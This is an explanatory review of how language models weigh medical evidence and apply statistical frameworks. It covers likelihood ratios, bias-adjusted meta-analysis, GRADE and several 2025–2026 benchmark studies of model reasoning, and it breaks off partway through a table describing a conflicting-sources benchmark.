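# How consistently language models weigh evidence and apply statistical frameworks

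## What it means to weigh evidence

Weighing evidence means deciding how much each piece of it should change a conclusion. Doctors, courts and scientists do this routinely, and statisticians have developed ways to calculate parts of it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have to do this too. People ask them whether a drug works or a diet is safe, and a useful answer has to draw on sources of very unequal strength. Testing how well models do this requires a standard for doing it well, and most of that standard comes from medicine and statistics.

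In an invented case, someone asks whether a herbal capsule relieves chronic back pain. A randomised trial, in which chance decided who received the capsule or a dummy, found no difference between the groups. But the manufacturer's website has dozens of testimonials from people whose pain lifted within weeks.

One answer might be, "The evidence is mixed. A trial found no benefit, but many users report great relief, so the capsule may be worth a try." Another might be, "Probably not, because a trial large enough to detect a useful effect found none. The testimonials add little, since back pain often eases by itself and people who stayed in pain don't appear on the website." Both answers mention the same facts, and the first contains no false statement about either source. They differ in the weight they give each piece of evidence, meaning how far it moves the conclusion.

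### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

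Suppose that, before the trial, a reasonable person gave the capsule a 20% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The trial had 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the relevant size) and a 5% false-positive rate (a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there were none). The trial found no effect. That result had a probability of 0.20 if the capsule works and 0.95 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.21 gives odds of about 0.053, which lowers the probability that the capsule works from 20% to about 5%.

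This calculation depends on the trial's power and false positive rate, not on the mere fact that it is a trial. A smaller trial with 30% power would have missed a real effect 70% of the time, so its null result would have a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and would lower the probability only to about 16%. A positive result from the larger trial would have a ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, and would raise the probability to 80%.

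Back pain comes and goes, so among several thousand buyers many will improve whether or not the capsule works. If only those who improved post testimonials, dozens of glowing ones are almost certain to appear either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, and the probability stays at about 5%. The testimonials are weak evidence because of this selection, and their informality has little to do with it. If the manufacturer had followed up every buyer and published the share who improved, that figure could provide some evidence, at least alongside a good estimate of how many would have improved anyway.

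The "mixed evidence" answer implies that the testimonials cancel the trial. To return the probability to 20%, they would need a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which means the website's collection of happy customers would have to be nearly five times as probable if the capsule works as if it doesn't. Counting the testimonials one by one produces a larger error. If thirty testimonials are each treated as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.2, the ratios multiply to about 237 and raise the probability from 5% to 93%. The error in each ratio is small, but every testimonial passed through the same filter, so the multiplication repeats the error thirty times.

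### Combining estimates, and allowing for bias

Researchers more often want to know how large an effect is than whether it exists. When several studies have estimated the same effect, they combine the estimates in a meta-analysis, which is essentially a weighted average. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe the standard scheme, inverse-variance weighting. It gives each study the weight 1/s², where s is the study's standard error (the typical amount by which chance shifts its estimate), so more precise studies count for more.

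Weighting each study by 1/s², where s is its standard error, works when chance is the only source of error, but it gives too much weight to studies that are precise and biased. In an observational study, researchers compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in age, wealth or severity of illness. Enrolling more people shrinks s but leaves those differences in place. To account for this bias, the weight becomes 1/(s² + b²), where b expresses how far systematic error might plausibly have moved the estimate in either direction.

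A small example, again invented, shows how much turns on b.

| | s | Weight, 1/s² | Share | b | Weight, 1/(s² + b²) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational study | 0.05 | 400 | 80% | 0.20 | 23.5 | 19% |
| Randomised trial | 0.10 | 100 | 20% | 0 | 100 | 81% |

The observational study gets four times the trial's weight if only precision counts, but with an allowance for bias of b = 0.20, the trial gets 81% of the total weight. If the observational study had estimated a benefit of 0.30 and the trial a benefit of zero, this allowance would lower the combined estimate from 0.24 to about 0.06, and the 95% interval would go from excluding zero (0.15 to 0.33) to including it (−0.12 to 0.23). Even with a million participants and a standard error near zero, the observational study's weight could not exceed 1/b², which is 25, a quarter of the trial's.

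Choosing b requires judgement. Villner and Bottai describe a simple proposal by Spiegelhalter and Best that sets a quality weight by study design: 1 for a randomised trial, 0.5 for a study based on a patient registry and 0.2 for a case series, a report on a set of treated patients with no comparison group. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) described a more detailed method. For each study, they imagined an idealised version free of internal flaws. They then asked assessors to compare the real study with the ideal one to judge internal bias (lack of rigour), and the ideal one with the policymakers' question to judge external bias (lack of relevance). The assessors marked a plausible range for each bias on a scale. If the assessors expected a bias in a particular direction, the method shifts the study's estimate as well as reducing its weight.

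Turner and colleagues tried this on eight comparative studies of anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one of the eight was a randomised trial. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate of benefit about 10% further from zero and almost tripled its variance. Accounting properly for bias is therefore different from being sceptical of every study that isn't a randomised trial.

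The external half of the scheme matters too. Villner and Bottai point out that trials tend to have low internal bias but often enrol a narrow group of patients under strict protocols, whereas observational studies are often closer to the people and the practice in question. *On the Use of Weighting for Personalized and Transparent Evidence Synthesis* (Shi and Zubizarreta, 2025) applies this point in a method that gives more weight to studies whose patients resemble the target population.

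### Evidence hierarchies and GRADE

Hardly anyone reading about back pain can estimate b. In practice, medicine instead uses the evidence hierarchy, which ranks types of study by how prone they are to systematic error. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually rank highest, followed by single trials, observational studies, case series, and finally expert opinion and reasoning from biological mechanisms.

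GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely adopted system for grading evidence. More than 100 organisations have endorsed it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers who use it assign an evidence grade, a rating of how well a body of evidence supports a claim. The four grades are high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "very low" means that the two probably differ markedly. Reviewers grade all the evidence on one outcome together, so the same trials may earn a high grade on survival and a low one on quality of life.

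Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers can then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, such as patients who knew which treatment they had received;
- imprecision, where the interval around the estimate is wide enough that its two ends would lead to different decisions;
- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question;
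- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Less often, assessors can raise the grade for three reasons: a very large effect, a clear dose-response gradient, or remaining confounding that would have made the effect look smaller than it is. These decisions require judgment, and BMJ Best Practice says that two people can assess the same evidence and reasonably reach different grades.

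*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified restatement of GRADE, starts a case series at low certainty and almost always lowers it to very low, because it has no untreated patients for comparison. Testimonials on a sales page are weaker still, since nobody tried to collect reports of failure.

But some anecdotes deserve a lot of weight. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, with no comparison group. It found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. Since almost nobody suffers a perforated bowel spontaneously in a given month, they regard these figures as no more prone to bias than those of a rigorous trial. A perforation soon after the procedure is close to impossible if the procedure did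 not cause it, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is almost zero and the ratio is very large. The denominator is much larger for relief from back pain, which often occurs without treatment.

The same reasoning applies to treatments with dramatic effects and to many side effects too rare for a trial to catch. If nearly every patient with some condition used to die and nearly every treated patient now lives, a handful of cases is strong evidence that the treatment works. A trial of a thousand patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one in ten thousand, and a few well-documented reports from doctors may be the first sign of it.

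### Should there be a hierarchy at all?

Some philosophers of medicine think the rankings do more harm than good. Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, argues that the case for ranking randomised controlled trials (RCTs) highest is about ideal trials, while doctors and patients only have real ones: "Ideal RCTs are a great idea, but some real RCTs are dreadful." One of his examples is RECORD, a trial that the maker of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone set up after smaller trials suggested that the drug harmed the heart. Its main outcome combined all cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, many of which probably had nothing to do with the drug, and this diluted any difference between the groups. Its participants were also unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40% of that in comparable people. Some observational work is also good. For example, the first evidence that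 smoking causes lung cancer came from large studies without randomisation.

Stegenga adds that the right ranking depends on the question. Most trials maximise their power to detect benefits, which reduces their power to detect harms, and most serious harms are discovered only after a drug is on sale, largely through anecdotal clinical reports. He also objects that a ranking offers no method for combining evidence from different levels, so users tend to ignore the lower ones.

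The best reply is to clarify what "higher" means. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, distinguishes four readings. The strictest is that any trial is stronger than any observational study, and another is that a trial is stronger when all else is equal. Jerkert rejects the first because studies of every kind vary so much in quality, and the second because it is hard to say what "all else equal" would mean for investigations as different as a trial and an argument from biological mechanism. The other two readings are more plausible. One is that trials are typically stronger, and the other is that the best achievable trial is stronger than the best achievable observational study. "Typically stronger" fits GRADE best, since its users start with the study design and then adjust the grade for the particulars. RECORD is not a counterexample on this reading, because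 the claim is only about what is typical.

Stegenga anticipated this move, arguing that reviewers who adjust for several properties of a study have effectively given up the hierarchy. He may be right, but then much of the disagreement is about what counts as a hierarchy. Jerkert concedes that an ordering is of little help in combining evidence, which is what bias-adjusted weights are for. A study's design provides a sensible first guess about its reliability, and details about the actual study should be able to overturn that guess. A test that marks a language model wrong whenever it trusts a particular observational study over a particular trial assumes the strictest of the four readings, which is also the least defensible.

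### A different problem: statistical frameworks

Trials, registries and testimonials are different kinds of evidence, but they can all bear on the same question, and they can be compared on a single scale once bias is accounted for, though that scale may be hard to use. Statistical frameworks pose a different problem because their results answer different questions, and adjusting for bias cannot turn an answer to one question into an answer to another.

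Frequentist inference treats the true effect as fixed but unknown, and evaluates a method by how often it would give wrong answers if the study were repeated many times. Its best-known product, the p-value, is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis and the model's assumptions hold. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to the hypothesis, starting with a prior and updating it as data arrive. The resulting probability describes how uncertain someone should be about the hypothesis, given that prior and those data.

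The capsule example shows how easily the two frameworks can be confused. The trial had a false-positive rate of 5%, and after its null result the capsule had a 5% chance of working, but the numbers match only by coincidence. If the prior had been 50% instead of 20%, the final probability would have been about 17%, and the false-positive rate would still have been 5%. The calculation used power and a false-positive rate, both frequentist quantities, in Bayes' rule. This was legitimate because it kept the meaning of each number and stated the prior. Framework mixing means illegitimately drawing a conclusion in one framework from a quantity that has its meaning only in another, as when someone reads a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the treatment does nothing. The two frameworks can also lead to different conclusions from the same data, and a writer who switches between them may not notice.

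Evidence that a model weighs sources poorly is not evidence that it misapplies statistics, or vice versa. A model could rank studies correctly and still misread every p-value in them, or it could handle the statistics correctly and then treat a sales page as enough to offset a trial's findings.

### Three senses of "equal weight"

The complaint that a language model gives strong and weak evidence equal weight can mean at least three things.

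Weighing evidence may mean deciding how much space to give each piece. If an answer about the capsule spends one paragraph on the trial and one of the same length on the testimonials, readers can easily take the equal length to mean equal support. Where the evidence clearly favours one side, this produces false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally supported when they are not. However, space is a weak guide to weight, because a careful writer may need four sentences to explain why the testimonials count for little and only one to report the trial.

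Weight may mean influence on the conclusion, measured by how the answer changes when someone adds or removes a piece of evidence. If a model puts the capsule's chances at 20%, lowers them to 5% when the trial is added and returns to 20% when the testimonials are added, the trial and the testimonials have had equal and opposite influence, however little room the testimonials occupy in the text. This sense is the closest to the likelihood ratio, and it usually matters most to anyone acting on the answer.

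Weighing evidence may also concern how confidently each finding is stated. An answer that flatly states "the capsule does not reduce pain" from one source and "the capsule brings relief within weeks" from another expresses the same certainty about both. GRADE exists largely to prevent this, by attaching a separate grade to each finding.

The three properties can vary independently, so a study that measures only one of them does not establish the others. A model might describe the trial at greater length and in more confident terms than the testimonials, yet still recommend the capsule because of the testimonials. Another might give each a matching paragraph and correctly conclude that the capsule probably does not work.

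### How a language model acquires its habits

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its numerical settings, often billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, which typically includes trial reports and statistics textbooks as well as advertisements and forum posts. In post-training, they adjust the model further using example answers, judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and rewards for answers that a program can check, such as sums. A model can learn a good deal about evidence in both stages, but neither requires it to calculate a likelihood ratio or an allowance for bias before it answers. It may therefore discuss randomisation and confounding fluently even when the strength of a study has not affected its conclusion.

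## Trials, weak studies and anecdotes: how models rank and use them

Making a language model choose between two kinds of evidence is one way to learn how it ranks them. For *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models in March and April 2026. About 113,000 were between types of evidence. Most of the rest were between values, such as security and tradition, or between sources, such as regulators and newspapers.

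Lee defined ten types of evidence: systematic reviews, controlled experiments, observational statistics, causal mechanisms, analogies, individual cases, expert judgement, lived experience, popular consensus and "sign-pattern" evidence. The last means inference from indicators, roughly as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. Lee tested all 45 possible pairs in seven professional fields, including medicine, law, defence and counselling, with varying severity and deadlines. A type's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose it. A model with no preference would give every type a win rate near 50%.

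| Model | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | Systematic reviews, 96.9% | Experiments, 87.2% | Observational statistics, 60.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Experiments, 87.1% | Systematic reviews, 85.4% | Causal mechanisms, 64.8% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Experiments, 77.6% | Systematic reviews, 75.9% | Sign patterns, 64.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Sign patterns, 72.9% | Systematic reviews, 70.3% | Experiments, 70.0% |
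| DeepSeek V3.2 | Sign patterns, 72.4% | Experiments, 70.4% | Systematic reviews, 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Sign patterns, 71.2% | Experiments, 67.0% | Systematic reviews, 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Sign patterns, 74.5% | Experiments, 68.1% | Systematic reviews, 58.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lived experience, 77.0% | Sign patterns, 75.8% | Individual cases, 62.3% |

Popular consensus came last for all eight, with win rates between 0.3% and 10.6%.

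The models did not treat all evidence alike. Seven of the eight put both systematic reviews and experiments in their top three. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked lived experience first and individual cases third, which looks like a preference for anecdotes over trials. Lee describes Claude, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen as leaning towards patterns and experience, but that is an overstatement for Gemma at least, since its win rate for sign patterns was less than three points above its win rate for systematic reviews.

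Claude Haiku 4.5 put experience first across all seven fields combined, and a person's own account is often the best evidence about, say, how they are coping with grief. Lee doesn't report the evidence rankings for each field, so they don't show whether the model would also put experience first on a question about a drug. Each prompt also named two types of evidence and a setting, and the model had to invent a dilemma before choosing. A model that tends to invent stories in which testimony is decisive will then choose testimony, and Lee acknowledges that the eight models were not responding to identical material.

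The wording of the invented scenarios clearly affected the models' choices between values. Lee had each model write five versions of every scenario, and depending on the model, all five led to the same value in only 57% to 69% of cases. Lee adds that at least three of the five always agreed, but this is almost unavoidable with five versions and two options. The paper gives no such figures for choices about evidence.

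Lee suggests that forced choices predict how a model will use real evidence, and that a model with GPT-5 Nano's ranking would lean on clinical guidelines while one with Claude's would give more weight to patients' reports. Lee did not test this, and there is good reason to doubt it. Lee concedes that forced choices show the order in which a model ranks types of evidence, but not how much weight it gives each. A model could choose the trial over the testimonials every time and still recommend the herbal capsule because of thirty testimonials.

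### Grading a body of evidence

Models can choose between "controlled experiment" and "lived experience" from the labels alone, but they do worse when they have to judge the quality of the evidence on a particular question.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from 8,533 systematic reviews by the non-profit Cochrane. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the clinical questions correctly. It chose the right category for the quality of the evidence, out of five, only 38.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 32.1% of the time. Both models were also poor at identifying whether trials and observational studies had reached different results. GPT-5 was right on 59.1% of these items and missed most of the cases where the results did differ.

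These scores partly measure memory, since the models saw the question but not the review. They also depend on an answer key that another model, GPT-4o, extracted from the abstracts. Wang and Chen checked 100 of the question-and-answer pairs by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the source.

The same study had a more encouraging result on American Heart Association guidelines, which give each recommendation a level of evidence. The model's average quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed the order of those levels: about 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations backed by several good trials, 3.9 for those with moderate evidence, and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. But the averages spanned little more than half a point, and within the moderate group the scores did not separate randomised from non-randomised evidence.

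GPT-5 also did better on questions based on widely cited reviews. It answered 59.1% of questions correctly when the underlying review had fewer than ten citations and 79.1% when it had more than a hundred. This pattern probably reflects how often a review's findings appeared in the training text, although a much-cited review may well be a good one.

### MedEvidence: giving models the studies

A better test of how models weigh evidence is to give them the studies and see what they conclude. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MedEvidence to do this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They started with 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Three annotators picked out statements comparing a treatment with a control and turned each into a question of the form "Is this outcome higher, lower, or the same when comparing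 A to B?" The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data, which meant the reviewers had found too little data to analyse.

The annotators then collected the studies behind each statement. In general, they kept a question only if studies with usable numbers accounted for at least 75% of the weight in the review's meta-analysis, so that a careful reader could in principle reproduce the conclusion. They also recorded the reviewers' GRADE rating if there was one. This produced 284 questions based on 329 articles, 114 in full text and the rest as abstracts.

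Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models on these questions, all from 2025 or earlier. The models had between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and included GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 4, Qwen3 and several medical models. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 reached 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on only 32.4%, so its answers clearly depended on the studies.

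Three clinicians answered 20 of the questions, spending only about ten minutes on each, and averaged 71.7%. The best model scored nine points lower, but 20 questions are too few to say much about a gap of that size.

Bigger models were more accurate up to about 70 billion parameters, and beyond that the gains were small. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no consistent advantage. Extra training on medical text never improved accuracy and usually reduced it. Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer. DeepSeek V3 scored 63.8% on questions with abstracts only and 46.0% on questions with full texts only. But the strongest models usually did slightly better with full texts than with abstracts of the same articles.

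### Missing scepticism

Polzak and colleagues also found that models usually agreed with the reviewers when the certainty of the evidence was high and often disagreed when it was low. Every model did badly on questions where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. The models rarely gave that answer and tended to choose "no difference" instead. Wang and Chen found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which correctly answered 76% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 37% of those whose answer was that there was not enough evidence.

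Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings. The individual failures support this conclusion better than the models' lower accuracy on weak evidence, which isn't enough by itself because weak evidence is harder for everyone to judge.

One question was whether the drug doxepin reduces the severity of fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The only relevant study, a trial in patients with insomnia, measured fatigue as a secondary outcome and reported a reduction compared with placebo (p = 0.02). DeepSeek R1 cited the p-value and answered "lower". The Cochrane reviewers had answered "insufficient data" because the trial had 12 patients. None of the 24 models compared got this right.

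R1 did not account for how much weaker a positive result is as evidence when it comes from such a small trial. Suppose the trial had a 20% chance of detecting a real effect on fatigue and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, compared with 16 for a positive result from the larger capsule trial. It should raise a 20% belief in the drug to 50%, whereas the larger trial's result would raise it to 80%. Even 50% is too high, because fatigue was a secondary outcome, and a trial that measures five unrelated outcomes has a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result when the drug does nothing.

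In another case the models had the full article, and again none agreed with the Cochrane reviewers. The article described a trial in schools that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone infected with the coronavirus. The reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 reported the interval, 0.75 to 1.22, and answered "no difference", but an interval that wide is compatible with a 25% reduction or a 22% increase. The model also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

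DeepSeek V3 did better on a question about a serious bowel disease in premature babies. Given a trial of 87 infants with two cases in one group and none in the other, it wrote that so few events could not settle the matter and correctly answered "uncertain effect". It was the only model to do so. Evidently it could recognise when a trial had too few events to be conclusive, but it did so inconsistently.

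Some answers that differ from the key are still suitably sceptical, however. One question was whether a device that closes a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. Three trials found no significant difference, though the third came close (p = 0.08) and favoured the device more clearly among patients who had received their assigned treatment as planned. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which was marked wrong because the benchmark records the reviewers' finding of no significant difference as "no difference". But a non-significant result may only mean that the trials were too small, so caution seems a good response to these three.

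Models also made the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to several studies taken together. In an example about chest compressions by untrained bystanders, three trials had each found no significant difference in survival between continuous compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. The model answered "no difference". The reviewers had combined the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with an interval from 1% to 46%. If the trials had been the same size and each had found a 21% increase, the p-value would have been about 0.24 for each trial and about 0.04 for all three combined. Inconclusive results that point the same way can be fairly conclusive together, but a model will miss this if it counts significant results instead of combining the estimates.

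Polzak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the studies behind a question agreed with the review and 41% when none did. The comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. When all the studies "agreed", the model had already reached the right answer from each one separately, so the gap is weaker evidence that models handle conflict badly than it appears.

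Polzak and colleagues tried giving models explicit instructions for weighing evidence. Their prompt cast the model as a Cochrane author, told it to note each study's design and size, and supplied a table of evidence levels from reviews of trials down to expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20%. The experiment does not show whether the models graded the evidence incorrectly or graded it correctly and then ignored the grades.

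A model that took every study at face value would give them equal weight, in the sense that a 12-patient trial with a p-value of 0.02 would change its answer as much as a large trial with the same p-value. The doxepin case seems to fit this pattern. MedEvidence can't show whether the pattern is general, because it never presents the same result in both a strong study and a weak one.

### The same answer from a better or worse source

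*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) came closer to that comparison. Kim and colleagues had a language model write pairs of supporting passages for school-level science questions. Both passages in a pair contained the correct answer, but in some pairs one attributed it to a controlled experiment and the other to a witness's observation. Other pairs contrasted a reputable source with an anonymous post or private individual, recent findings with older ones, or detailed statements with general ones. The researchers gave these passages to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and asked for an answer and a stated confidence.

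Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger passage in every kind of pair. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.015). Accuracy was less orderly:

| Stronger passage compared with weaker | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compared with eyewitness | Higher | Higher |
| Recent compared with older findings | Higher | Higher |
| Reputable compared with anonymous source | Higher | Lower |
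| Detailed compared with general statement | Higher | Lower |

A reputable source made the models more confident but less accurate. Both passages gave the right answer, and a model could have missed it in the reputable version because of its style or length, so this result does not show that the models trusted anonymous posts more. The result also depended on the method. When Kim and colleagues asked each question several times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed, the reputable source raised both confidence and accuracy. Stronger evidence did not raise confidence when they measured it by the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

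The experiment shows that two models from 2024 responded to the source of a claim, at least in their stated confidence, which counts against strictly equal weighting. It can't show whether a good source would have led the models to accept a wrong answer, because no source in these pairs gave a wrong answer.

Another part of the study used passages that reached the correct answer by luck, for example through a guess or a vague memory. Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 73% of the science questions correctly. With a lucky guess to read, it answered 88% correctly, close to the 91.5% it got with the original textbook passage. Its stated confidence was 90% with the guess and 99% with the textbook. In this comparison, the weaker source lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence but had little effect on its answers. Across both models and all their question sets, however, Kim and colleagues found no significant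 difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable passages.

### False claims in discharge notes

In a much larger experiment, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) tested how 20 open-source and proprietary models respond to false claims. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), errors in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations did.

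The study used 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some of the false claims came from online discussions and some from simulated cases. The discharge notes were real documents, and the researchers inserted one false recommendation into each. In one example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the false recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

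Models found a false claim more convincing in a hospital document than in a forum post. This is hard to reconcile with simply giving every source equal weight, and it suggests that models respond to the look of authority. Klang, who co-led the study, draws the same conclusion. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes him as saying that a claim's correctness matters less to the models than "how it is written".

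The comparison may not support that conclusion. The discharge notes and the social media posts apparently contained different false claims, so the claim varied along with the source and the style. Some online myths are also notorious, and a model may reject them because it was trained on many rebuttals. A cleaner test would put the same false sentence in a discharge note and a forum post.

It is also reasonable to trust a discharge note more than a stranger on the internet, since doctors' notes are usually more accurate. The models' error was to rely on the type of document when judging specific claims that a doctor would have questioned, such as the claim that cold milk stops bleeding.

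### The supplied trial or prior belief

In all these experiments, a model could use what it had learned in training as well as the text it was given. If it relies mainly on its training, changing the quality of the supplied studies will have little effect on its answers, even if it understands those studies well.

Wang and Chen found that supplied text can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When they retested GPT-5 on questions it had answered wrongly, it got 79% right with the abstract of the relevant review and 10% with unrelated abstracts. With three abstracts from a search of the medical database PubMed, a more realistic form of help, it got only 23% right.

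Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, compared how well models classify trials from text and from memory. He asked three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, whether each of 250 cancer trials from major journals had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 63% to 67% of the time when given only the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. Always answering "positive" would have been right 58% of the time, so the DOI carried a little information, perhaps because the models remembered some of the trials.

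Windisch then edited the abstracts so that successful trials appeared to have failed and vice versa. The models followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. Adding the original DOI, which might have pointed a model to the true result, hardly changed this. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99%, Gemini 3 Flash went from 98% to 97% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 96% to 95%.

Following the text was right for this task, because the models had to report what an abstract said about a trial, not decide whether the treatment works. A model might report a surprising result faithfully and still give it little weight in its own conclusion.

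In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models medical evidence altered so that an answer faithful to it should differ from a sensible one. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence, along with the trials behind them, and replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They left the rest of the trial reports unchanged. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

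When given only the question, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" for the strange treatments than for the real ones. Once they were also given the altered trials, their answers were much the same as for the original treatments. The models treated toxic substances and household objects much like made-up words. Mo and colleagues then told the models to be sceptical, which helped somewhat, but for every model the average rise in "uncertain" answers over the real treatment stayed below 13 percentage points.

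The models occasionally objected in their written reasoning. One response pointed out that cocaine would not be part of a treatment for HIV and questioned the article. More often, the reasoning either gave no sign of noticing a problem or explained it away, as when a model suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. When the altered trials involved toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no awareness that anything was wrong.

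Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to tell real treatments from non-medical objects, then used it to track the word "toaster" through an altered trial report. After about six mentions, the probe classified the toaster as a treatment. Scattering the word through unrelated trial sentences did not produce the full shift. This is a case study of one word, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the larger models, whose answers depended less on prior knowledge about an object once a trial report presented it as medicine.

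The questions asked what a set of studies showed, so "lower" may be a correct description of a fictional trial. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to the text they receive, and they don't claim to know exactly where that should stop. As a judgement about the world, though, the answer is indefensible. If someone gives a toaster a one-in-a-million chance of lowering blood pressure, a positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises this only to about one in 62,500. It is far more probable that somebody has tampered with the report. The models could have stated the trial's result and added that they didn't believe it, but they rarely expressed any doubt, even when Mo and colleagues asked for free-form answers instead of multiple choice.

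## Conflicting sources: which features change the conclusion

*Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. A model that answers from such results has to favor some sources over others. To judge how it does this, researchers need to measure both recognition, which is whether the model identifies a feature of the evidence when asked, and influence, which is how that feature changes the model's conclusion.

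If a model gives the same answer regardless of which of two disagreeing witnesses has the better record, it may have failed to detect the difference in their records, or it may have detected the difference and given it no weight. To find out which, the researcher has to ask the model directly which witness has the better record. The question has to be asked in a separate conversation because it would draw attention to reliability and might change the model's decision.

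Language models can recognize that an answer is wrong and still use it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models candidate answers from outside sources, such as a calculator. They tested in separate trials whether a model could tell that a candidate was wrong and whether it used the candidate anyway. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong candidates they correctly rejected when asked to check them.

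### A benchmark that separates the two

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) applied this separation to disagreements between sources. They tested 13 models on 500 fictional cases they had written. The 300 core cases provide the most tightly matched comparisons, 120 vary the structure (for example, the number of sources), and 80 use more natural prose. Each case produces 48 separate requests. Of these, 28 test recognition, and 18 ask the model to choose between two possible states of affairs, A and B, while the evidence still conflicts or falls short of proof. The other two add a trusted record that settles the matter.

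To measure influence, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's choices in versions of a case that differ in one feature.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Source history | A's source was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases, B's in 4 of 8 | The two sources exchange records |
| Evidence quality | A photograph, log, document or recording gives an object's full identifier | Part of the identifier is missing |
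| Independence | The reports come from separate original records | The reports relay one original record |
| Event time | A report describes 12:00, after a trusted record from 10:00 | The report describes 08:00 |
| Text order | The trusted record comes first in the prompt | The reports come first |

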